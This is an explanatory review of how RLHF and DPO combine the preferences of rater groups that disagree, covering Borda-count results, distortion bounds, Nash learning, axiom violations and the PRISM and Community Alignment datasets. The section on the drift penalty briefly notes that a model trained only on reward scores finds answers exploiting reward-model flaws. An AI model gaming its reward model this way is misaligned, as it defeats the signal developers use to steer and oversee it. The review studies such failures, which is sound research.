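# Combining Human Feedback on AI When Raters Split into Many Groups

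## From human ratings to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. These people, called raters here and annotators or labelers in many papers, compare pairs of answers. A statistical model turns their choices into a score for any answer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. Developers usually merge all the raters' judgments into one score, which is reasonable as long as the raters want roughly the same things.

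Raters often disagree, and they can split into many groups, much as voters do in a country with six parties. A single score then has to represent people who would have scored the answers differently. Pollsters have long experience of estimating opinion in divided electorates, and some of their methods may carry over to AI feedback. Whether they help depends on whether the problem is who the raters are, how a developer combines their judgments, or having too little data to be sure of the result.

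### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that recent sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The training data include the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the rater's reason. The rater may have wanted the right name, or may have liked the caution, which somebody else would have found tiresome.

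Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the quality at stake is something like tone or creativity. To get from choices to scores they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

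$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters should choose each one half the time. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, they should choose A 73 percent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88 percent. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

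A reward model extends this to answers that nobody has rated. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. In the simplest version, where the score is a weighted sum of text features, training is logistic regression on the differences between the chosen answer's features and the rejected answer's.

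In the last step of RLHF the developer trains the language model itself against the reward model. The quantity to maximize is the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is needed because reward models have flaws, and a language model trained only to maximize the score will find answers that exploit them. The best possible $\pi$ is exactly the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

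When raters disagree, the constant $\tau$ strongly affects how often the trained model gives the majority's answer. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, the starting model gives each half the time, and 60 percent of raters choose A. The fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\tau = 1$, the trained model gives A 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. With $\tau = 0.1$, it gives A 98 percent of the time.

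Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut to the same place. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and the trick is to read the exact solution backwards. If the best model is the starting model times $e^{r/\tau}$, then the score of an answer must equal $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels:

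$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) now lets the developer fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This is simpler to run, but as Liu and colleagues point out, DPO still assumes that one hidden score per answer explains everyone's choices.

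### The missing rater

None of these formulas has a term for who is rating. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model therefore assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism and that any disagreement between them is noise around a common score.

The 60 percent vote for answer A could come from a population in which everyone leans slightly toward A and would choose it six times in ten, or from one in which 60 percent of people always choose A and 40 percent always choose B. The fitted gap is 0.41 either way, but in the second population answer A fails the same 40 percent of people every time. With one vote per rater on each prompt, a developer can't tell the two populations apart from that prompt alone. They would need repeated votes from the same people, or those people's votes on related prompts.

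One common refinement gives each rater a reliability parameter $\beta$, so that the probability becomes $\sigma(\beta(r(A) - r(B)))$. A rater with a high $\beta$ follows the shared score closely, and a rater with $\beta$ near zero picks almost at random. This helps with careless raters but does little for people who carefully and consistently want something else. Every rater with a positive $\beta$ is still assumed to rank the answers in the same order, so dissenters can only be treated as unreliable. Liu and colleagues describe richer versions, in which reliability varies with the topic or the score itself varies with the rater's background. They think the harder problem is deciding what to estimate in the first place: an average over everyone, a score for each subgroup, a score for each person, or some compromise that holds up across groups.

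### What the labs use in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared, "post-training" mostly meant RLHF, but it now includes other methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Human comparisons belong to preference tuning, which Lambert associates largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Disagreement between raters matters most there, since a check such as a unit test for code doesn't depend on what raters prefer.

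Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. As a result, roughly comparable documents now exist for the leading labs.

Google is the most direct about using human preferences. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the post-training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, the generation before Gemini 4, included human-preference data. Google also collects comparisons from users through "Inline Preference Voting", according to company documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced in June. Users choose the response they prefer, and Google may use the vote to improve its models. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service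 that lets business customers tune a Gemini model on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers, so the customer picks the raters.

Anthropic combines human comparisons with written principles. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", and post-training as a whole aims at the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic's notice on model training describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It also mentions Constitutional AI, a technique in which a model judges answers against written principles. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning, feedback that users send through buttons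 in the product, and synthetic data from the company's own models. "Preference data" could cover choices by people, by models or by both.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data from earlier GPT-5 models, and material that vendors and experienced professionals created. It doesn't mention preference comparisons, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped them, because the EU form mainly covers where data came from and hardly covers how a company used it. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could refer to human or automatic graders.

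So human comparisons are still in use at Google and Anthropic, and probably at OpenAI. Their weight in training is unclear, because none of the three EU summaries gives the number of raters, their countries, the ratio of human to machine judgments, or the rule for combining them. People still disagree when a company shifts to written principles, but the people who draft the principles decide whose wishes prevail, rather than a count of votes. A model that judges answers may also have learned from human comparisons itself.

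### Groups, sizes and distances

A preference group is a set of raters whose judgments are more like each other's than like other people's. Its members need not share a demographic label. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of attempts to make models reflect human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note that people with similar backgrounds can still differ in lasting ways, so age or nationality is at best a rough guide to which group a rater belongs to. Fragmentation is the division of a population into several preference groups, none of which represents the views of most people.

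Counting groups is a poor way to measure this. A population with shares of 90, 5, 3 and 2 percent has four groups and is close to unanimous. Political scientists met the same difficulty with parliaments full of tiny parties, and their usual answer is an effective number, which here is one divided by the sum of the squared group shares:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum is the chance that two people drawn at random come from the same group. For two groups with 60 and 40 percent, the sum is $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$, and the effective number is 1.9. For four groups with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the sum is 0.30, and the effective number is 3.3. The lopsided population above has an effective number of 1.2. When all groups are the same size, the effective number is the number of groups.

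An effective number of 2 or more does not rule out a majority group, which matters for the definition of fragmentation. The effective number is always at least 2 when no group has a majority, but one group of 55 percent alongside forty-five groups of 1 percent each also gives 3.3. It is safer to report each group's share alongside the effective number.

The groups' shares and the index don't measure how far apart the groups are. Suppose two populations both split 60 to 40. In the first, the larger group chooses answer A 55 percent of the time and the smaller group chooses it 45 percent of the time. In the second, the figures are 95 and 5 percent. Both populations have an effective number of 1.9, but two people from opposite groups would agree about half the time in the first and about one time in ten in the second. The distance also depends on the prompt. Raters who all want the correct name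 of a president may still disagree about whether an answer to another question should include a warning, so a population can be fragmented on some questions and nearly united on others.

### Three ways to fail

A model trained on human feedback may serve some people badly because the pool of raters is unrepresentative. It may also do so because the rule for combining ratings discards information, which would happen even with a perfect pool, or because there are too few ratings from small groups to know what those groups want. These problems need different remedies. In an invented example, making the pool representative does little to fix the other two problems.

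A company wants its chatbot to respond well to people in mourning. Raters compare a reply that offers practical advice with one that offers religious consolation. The population has the four groups from the earlier example, and the company's first pool of raters draws heavily from the largest group.

| Preference group | Share of population | Share of first pool | Chance of choosing the practical reply |
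|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly practical | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Mildly practical | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Mildly religious | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| Strongly religious | 10% | 2% | 5% |

In the first pool, the practical reply wins 79 percent of comparisons. The company notices the imbalance and recruits again until the pool matches the population. The practical reply now wins about 62 percent, the correct figure for the population. A pollster might instead keep the old pool and use poststratification, which averages the groups' estimates, weighted by their true population shares.

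Correcting the pool barely changes the chatbot's behavior. If the starting model gave the two replies equally often and $\tau$ is 0.1, training on the first pool produces the practical reply in all but about two of every million conversations. Training on the corrected pool produces it in 99 of every hundred. The two religious groups are 30 percent of the population, but they then see the reply they would usually choose in about one of every hundred conversations. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because any single reply must disappoint somebody. Theorists call the worst case of such losses distortion. But merging the ratings into one score also loses the information that the disagreement follows group lines, which a developer could have used, for example by having the chatbot ask what kind of help the person wants.

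A larger $\tau$ would bring the model's replies closer to 62 percent practical, but matching the overall split would not ensure that the model represents each group correctly. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, one of which prefers an option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still reproduces the overall 50-50 split exactly, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

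Correcting the pool also leaves the shortage of data in place. Suppose the corrected pool supplies 1,000 comparisons, one per rater, spread evenly over 50 topics, one of which is mourning. The strongly religious group contributes about 100 comparisons, two of them on mourning. If both of those raters choose the religious reply, the company learns very little, since two people with no preference would do the same a quarter of the time. Finer groups make this worse. Wu and Bodhwani warn that an estimate by age, gender and religion together may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate by gender alone.

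More data would fix the shortage but would not change the combining rule. With a million comparisons, the company would know the 62 percent figure almost exactly, but its chatbot would still give the practical reply 99 times in a hundred. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. A separate reward model for each group would keep the information that the merged score loses, but the model for the strongly religious group would have only those 100 comparisons to learn from. Recruiting more raters from that group would help, but it would make the pool unrepresentative again unless the company weighted their answers down when computing an overall score.

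## Mathematical results on one reward for many groups

In the mourning example, the merged score favored the practical reply because that reply won 62 percent of comparisons. With only two answers, a fitted score can only follow the majority of votes. With three or more, an answer may beat one rival 60 percent of the time and lose to another 55 percent of the time, so scoring the answers requires a rule for combining wins and losses. In RLHF, the Bradley-Terry fit supplies that rule, and mathematicians have identified it.

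### A score that counts wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins when the rival answer and the rater are both drawn at random.

A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, contains a short proof. Suppose the developer has unlimited data and can give every answer to a prompt its own score $r$. At the best fit, moving one answer's score slightly up or down brings no improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each answer $y$ and a random rival $z$,

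$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \text{ preferred to } z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

The left side is the Borda count. The right side is the share of wins predicted from the scores. It increases with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof doesn't require a single Bradley-Terry formula to describe all the raters, so it holds no matter how much they disagree.

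In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed that DPO also follows this order, raising an answer's probability relative to the starting model more when its Borda count is higher. If a developer collects several votes on each pair and keeps only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice, the fit instead ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in head-to-head majority votes (the Copeland rule). A 51 percent win then counts as much as a unanimous one.

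The Borda count favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group gives long summaries a value of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3 percent of comparisons against either other length, so they get the highest fitted score.

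The result also depends on which rival answers the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two equal groups and three answers. Raising one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Language models make this problem worse by producing many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies can change the scores of unrelated answers, and a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many similar ones.

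Similar reversals occur with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues took a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and inferred how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each reply. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. Ranking by average value put "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each reply appeared as the alternative in comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question and found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys, but they don't show how common such reversals are in AI feedback.

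### Frequent wins and low satisfaction

Even with two answers, the one that wins more comparisons may satisfy people less on average. Suppose each person's satisfaction $u$ with an answer ranges from 0 to 1, and each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring A to B with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(A) - u(B)))$. The scale $\beta$ is 5 for everyone, so a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time.

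| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of raters | 0.65 | 0.35 | 81.8% |
| 30% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 0.455 | 0.545 | 57.4% |

Answer A wins 57.4 percent of comparisons, so its score is about 0.30 higher than B's. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives A 95 percent of the time, even though B has the higher average satisfaction.

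The formula causes this by giving strong preferences less than proportional weight. The minority's preference is more than three times as strong as the majority's (1 against 0.3), but it moves the probability of a choice away from one half by only about one and a half times as much (49 percentage points against 32). No preference, however strong, can move it by more than 50 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its raters come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Low-income students badly need this information, but training on the merged score makes the chatbot mention the grant less. A better pool of raters would help only if it had enough low-income students to win the comparison, because the combining rule ignores most of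 the difference in need.

Average satisfaction is open to dispute as a standard. It assumes that a score of 0.3 means the same thing for everyone, and it can give great influence to a few people with extreme wishes, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues defend it on technical grounds. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a group's scores, so adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves the data unchanged. They proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores rank answers the same way whatever constants are added. This excludes objectives such as maximizing the satisfaction of the worst-off group, unless the developer has some other way to fix each group's zero point.

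Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average satisfaction when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness may meet this condition, but divisive answers violate it because opinions about them vary much more than opinions about bland ones.

A better formula can't recover the average from anonymous votes, because very different populations can cast the same votes. If everyone valued A at 0.53 and B at 0.47, A would again win 57.4 percent of comparisons, but it would also have the higher average satisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this problem is general when people always choose the answer they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous formula for choice probabilities.

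### The missing variance

Shirali and colleagues also worked out an approximation for what the standard fit leaves out. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a rater's own scores for two answers (in the example above, $\beta$ times the difference in satisfaction), and $\bar\Delta$ its average over all raters. To recover average satisfaction, DPO would need the observed win rate to equal $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. A closer approximation is

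$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

where $\sigma''$ measures how sharply the S-shaped curve bends. The added term grows with the variance of people's preferences, and it vanishes if everyone agrees or if the average preference is exactly neutral.

In the 70/30 example, $\Delta$ is 1.5 for the majority and −5 for the minority. The average is −0.45, which favors B, and the variance is 8.9. If everyone held the average preference, A would win 39 percent of comparisons. Adding the variance term raises the estimate to 62 percent. The true figure is 57 percent, so the correction is too large, but it explains why A wins most comparisons even though the average preference favors B.

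A developer can't estimate this variance from anonymous single votes, but two votes from the same person help. Shirali and colleagues designed a corrected version of DPO for data that pairs each comparison with another by the same rater. Halpern and colleagues describe stronger results for preferences that depend linearly on known features. In that case, under mild further conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preference types.

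When every preference type votes on every pair, Shirali and colleagues found an objective that trains the policy directly, without separate reward models, and leads to the best policy given enough data. It uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they proved that no direct objective can use the other pairs and still reach the best policy. If the types voted like independent coin flips, two types would agree on half of all pairs and six types on about 3 percent. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses more of the data but takes more computation and storage.

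Another option is to detect disagreement without trying to remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. Raters had judged half the pairs in the training data for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the data did not show which standard applied to each pair. The answers themselves could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful reply higher 25 percent of the time, against 4 percent for one trained only on harmlessness. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced that rate from 25 to 13 percent in the better of two versions, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

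### How much satisfaction a method can lose

When perfect recovery is impossible, a bound on the loss is still useful. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured this loss as distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They assumed satisfaction between 0 and 1, a Bradley-Terry formula for each person with a shared scale $\beta$, and unlimited data. In the 70/30 example, the best achievable average is 0.545 and always giving A delivers 0.455, a ratio of 1.20.

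They proved that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.53 at $\beta = 5$ and 5.00 at $\beta = 10$. The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently, which may seem backward. But a rater who hesitates between two answers reveals that they are close in value, while a rater who always picks the better one reveals nothing about how much better it is.

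The proof uses a population whose comparisons do not reveal its best answer. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and 2.5 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 97.5 percent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The special answer's average satisfaction is about 0.025, compared with about 0.010 for every other answer. But with these shares, every answer wins half its comparisons against every other, so no method can find the special answer except by luck.

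If each person gives two or more comparisons, a method might identify the minority from its voting pattern. Even then, the bound applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer, which includes most well-regarded voting rules.

When nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF picks the Borda winner and does somewhat worse than the bound. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is then at most the bound squared (6.42 at $\beta = 5$) and, for large $\beta$, at least about $\beta$, which is twice the minimum.

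Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum exactly. It treats training as a game between two models instead of learning a single score. Each model produces an answer, a rater picks one, and the goal is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Without a limit on drift, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers with the same property. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third.

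The proof that Nash learning is optimal starts with the fact that no opponent beats the trained model on average, so the model that maximizes average satisfaction doesn't either. A win rate of at least one half against that model limits how much lower the trained model's satisfaction can be, because the S-shaped curve can exaggerate a weak preference relative to a strong one by at most a known factor, which is the bound above.

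This guarantee is about the average and does little for minorities. If one answer beats every other, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. Without a drift limit, Nash learning always gives A in the 70/30 example and the practical reply in the mourning example.

### Staying close to the starting model

Gölz and colleagues found that the penalty for drifting from the starting model can make RLHF's distortion far worse. Their example has three answers, and one of them, C, appears in almost all comparisons although the starting model almost never gives it. The numbers below are one way to fill in the example at $\beta = 5$.

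| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Answer C is by far the best, but the limit on drift means the trained model can give it only rarely. That leaves A and B, and A is over six times better on average. But the reward model has learned about A and B mainly from their comparisons with C. B wins 3.6 percent of those and A only 3.2 percent, because the few people who love B vote for it almost every time. So B gets the higher score, and the trained model gives B. At $\beta = 10$, the same construction works with a minority of 0.016 percent, and A is then about 600 times better than B. The possible loss grows exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no limit if the developer can choose arbitrarily which answers to pair.

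Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares only models that stay within the limit. A beats B in 71 percent of direct comparisons, so Nash learning chooses A. Its distortion stays at the minimum for any starting model and any limit.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later analysis by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the starting model gives. They studied a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the largest mismatch, and without a mismatch it is within a constant factor of the minimum. A developer who collects comparisons on the starting model's own answers is therefore in a much better position than one who reuses comparisons of another model's answers. Oko and colleagues conclude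 in their lay summary that RLHF does not usually fail just because users differ.

A worst-case bound describes the least favorable population that the assumptions allow, not a typical one. A high ratio can also go with a small loss. In the coin-flip population, missing the special answer gives a ratio of 2.5 but lowers satisfaction by only 0.015 points, while the 70/30 example has a ratio of 1.20 and a loss of 0.09 points. Measured ratios can be low too. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all possible replies to a prompt, so this result doesn't establish a typical ratio for chatbots.

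### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can have its own score, but a reward model used in practice applies the same weights to the features of every answer. Because of this constraint, a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of features, can rank answer X above answer Y even though every rater prefers Y. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for the Bradley-Terry fit and essentially every other convex training objective.

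Their counterexample needs only two groups and two features, say detail and warmth. The majority likes both equally, while the minority dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Majority's value | Minority's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A. Since the votes don't show how strong the preferences are, the best-fitting model spaces the three scores evenly. The only weights that do this put all the weight on detail and none on warmth. If a fourth answer is added that is very close to C but has slightly less detail and slightly more warmth, both groups prefer it to C, but the fitted model gives it a lower score because it has less detail. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of every answer so that the additions barely change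 the original fit. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note an incorrect value in the published proof, but the result holds once that value is corrected.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When groups disagree about a direction in feature space, large score gaps along it raise the loss because they make some of the votes very unlikely under the model. The weights therefore have to stay small, and comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features influence them most. A unanimous preference between two nearly identical answers has almost no influence on them.

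Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem persists for more flexible models, namely polynomial scores of any fixed degree and, within suitable limits on the weights, neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. They restored unanimity for linear models by changing the data, in an idealized setting where comparisons point in all directions equally often and the compared answers are always equally far apart. Even then, the model can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

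Other researchers change the rule. Ge and colleagues build a ranking from the top down. They consider answers in order of how many majority contests they win, and place each one only if a linear score can produce the ranking without breaking a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues instead allow a correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest corrections that respect unanimous and majority preferences. Because these corrections don't help with new answers, they also developed a method that penalizes the linear score for each violation. On a real deliberation dataset, this method produced 16 percent fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

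These proofs show that bad arrangements of answers exist, but they don't show how often such arrangements occur with a full-sized reward model. They also have little to do with fragmentation, because two groups are enough for the failure and, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, unanimous preferences become rarer as the number of raters grows.

### Whether more groups make it worse

The distortion results do not show that a population with six groups fares worse than one with two. The bounds depend on $\beta$ and hold for any population, however many groups it has, and the worst cases above need only two blocs, one of them very small.

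More groups can even lower the ratio. If the minority in the 70/30 example splits into three groups, each with 10 percent of raters and each valuing a different answer at 1 and everything else at 0, the effective number of groups rises from 1.7 to 1.9. The majority still values A at 0.65 and each of the other answers at 0.35. A now has the highest average satisfaction, at 0.455 against 0.345 for each of the others, so choosing by the merged score gives the best single answer and the ratio falls from 1.20 to 1.

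The minority is no better off. Distortion compares a method with the best single policy for everyone, and that policy has become worse. The best single answer achieved 0.545 before the split and achieves 0.455 after it, while giving each group its favorite would achieve 0.755 in both cases. If equal groups each value only their own favorite answer, any single policy achieves an average of one half with two groups and one sixth with six. Theory therefore supports a version of the claim: as groups with incompatible wishes multiply, a single policy can fall further short of giving each group its favorite, however well the developer combines the ratings.

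The loss from combining ratings depends more on the sizes of the groups and the distance between them than on the number of groups. Suppose a minority values B at 1 and A at 0, and the majority prefers A by some smaller amount. With $\beta = 5$ and a minority of 30 percent, the vote and the average disagree whenever the majority's preference is between 0.18 and 0.43. Both favor B below that range and A above it. With a minority of 10 percent, the range is 0.04 to 0.11, so a small group can prevail only when everyone else is nearly indifferent.

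The variance term leads to a similar conclusion, since by this measure a polarized population is harder for a single score than a fragmented one. For two groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$ whose score differences are $d$ apart, the variance is $p(1-p)d^2$, so doubling $d$ quadruples it. For a fixed range of opinion, the variance is largest with two equal groups at the extremes. Four equal groups spread evenly over the same range have only 56 percent as much variance.

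Group size matters most when people choose very consistently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies linear preferences and a model that chooses between answers with the probabilities its scores imply. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, and each rater's share of the votes is the same on every question, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on people as letting a randomly drawn rater decide. Each group's influence then equals its share of the ratings, regardless of how much its members care. A developer who optimizes harder against the score, as with $\tau = 0.1$, would give the majority more influence than its share of the ratings.

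The number of groups more directly affects how much data is needed. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that tailors answers to users' groups, which may overlap. It guarantees all groups the minimum distortion at once, with each group's distortion measured against the best single policy for that group. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. Going from five equal groups to ten would therefore slightly more than double the number of comparisons. In the coffee experiment, the method lowered the ratio for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08.

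The method requires the developer to define the groups in advance and to know which groups each user belongs to during training and use. A group's distortion approaches 1 when almost all its members share a favorite answer and the model can give that answer within the limit on drift. Brodkey and colleagues proved that when group membership is unrelated to what people want, no method can guarantee better than the original bound for any group, however many people it asks.

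## Studies of how raters disagree

Brodkey and colleagues' method relies on groups that a developer can identify. Demographic groups are the easiest to identify, since raters can report their age, gender or country when they sign up. Studies of real raters find plenty of disagreement, but researchers dispute how much of it corresponds to these groups.

### Two collections of preferences

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the example about the South African president, draws on 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. In Britain and the United States, they matched their samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate.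 White, Western and educated people are still overrepresented.

Kirk and colleagues first surveyed participants about their background and how a language model should behave, then asked each of them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation. The study collected 8,011 conversations.

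In the survey, most participants agreed that a model's answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed much less on whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Those ratings formed a single broad peak rather than two camps. These stated preferences were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for choosing particular answers, so a survey about AI in general is a poor substitute for ratings of actual answers.

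The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among US participants, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. No model suited most people. When US participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they rated it highest only 45 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance.

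Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of raters. Each panel picked the model with its highest average rating, and the researchers measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger panels usually made better choices. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the US sample as a whole slightly better but suited non-White participants worse, a loss that a check of average satisfaction would have missed.

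*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. One produced Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid raters. Raters chose the best of four answers, either to their own prompts or to ones the researchers supplied. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement about the same answers, whereas in PRISM each person wrote their own prompts.

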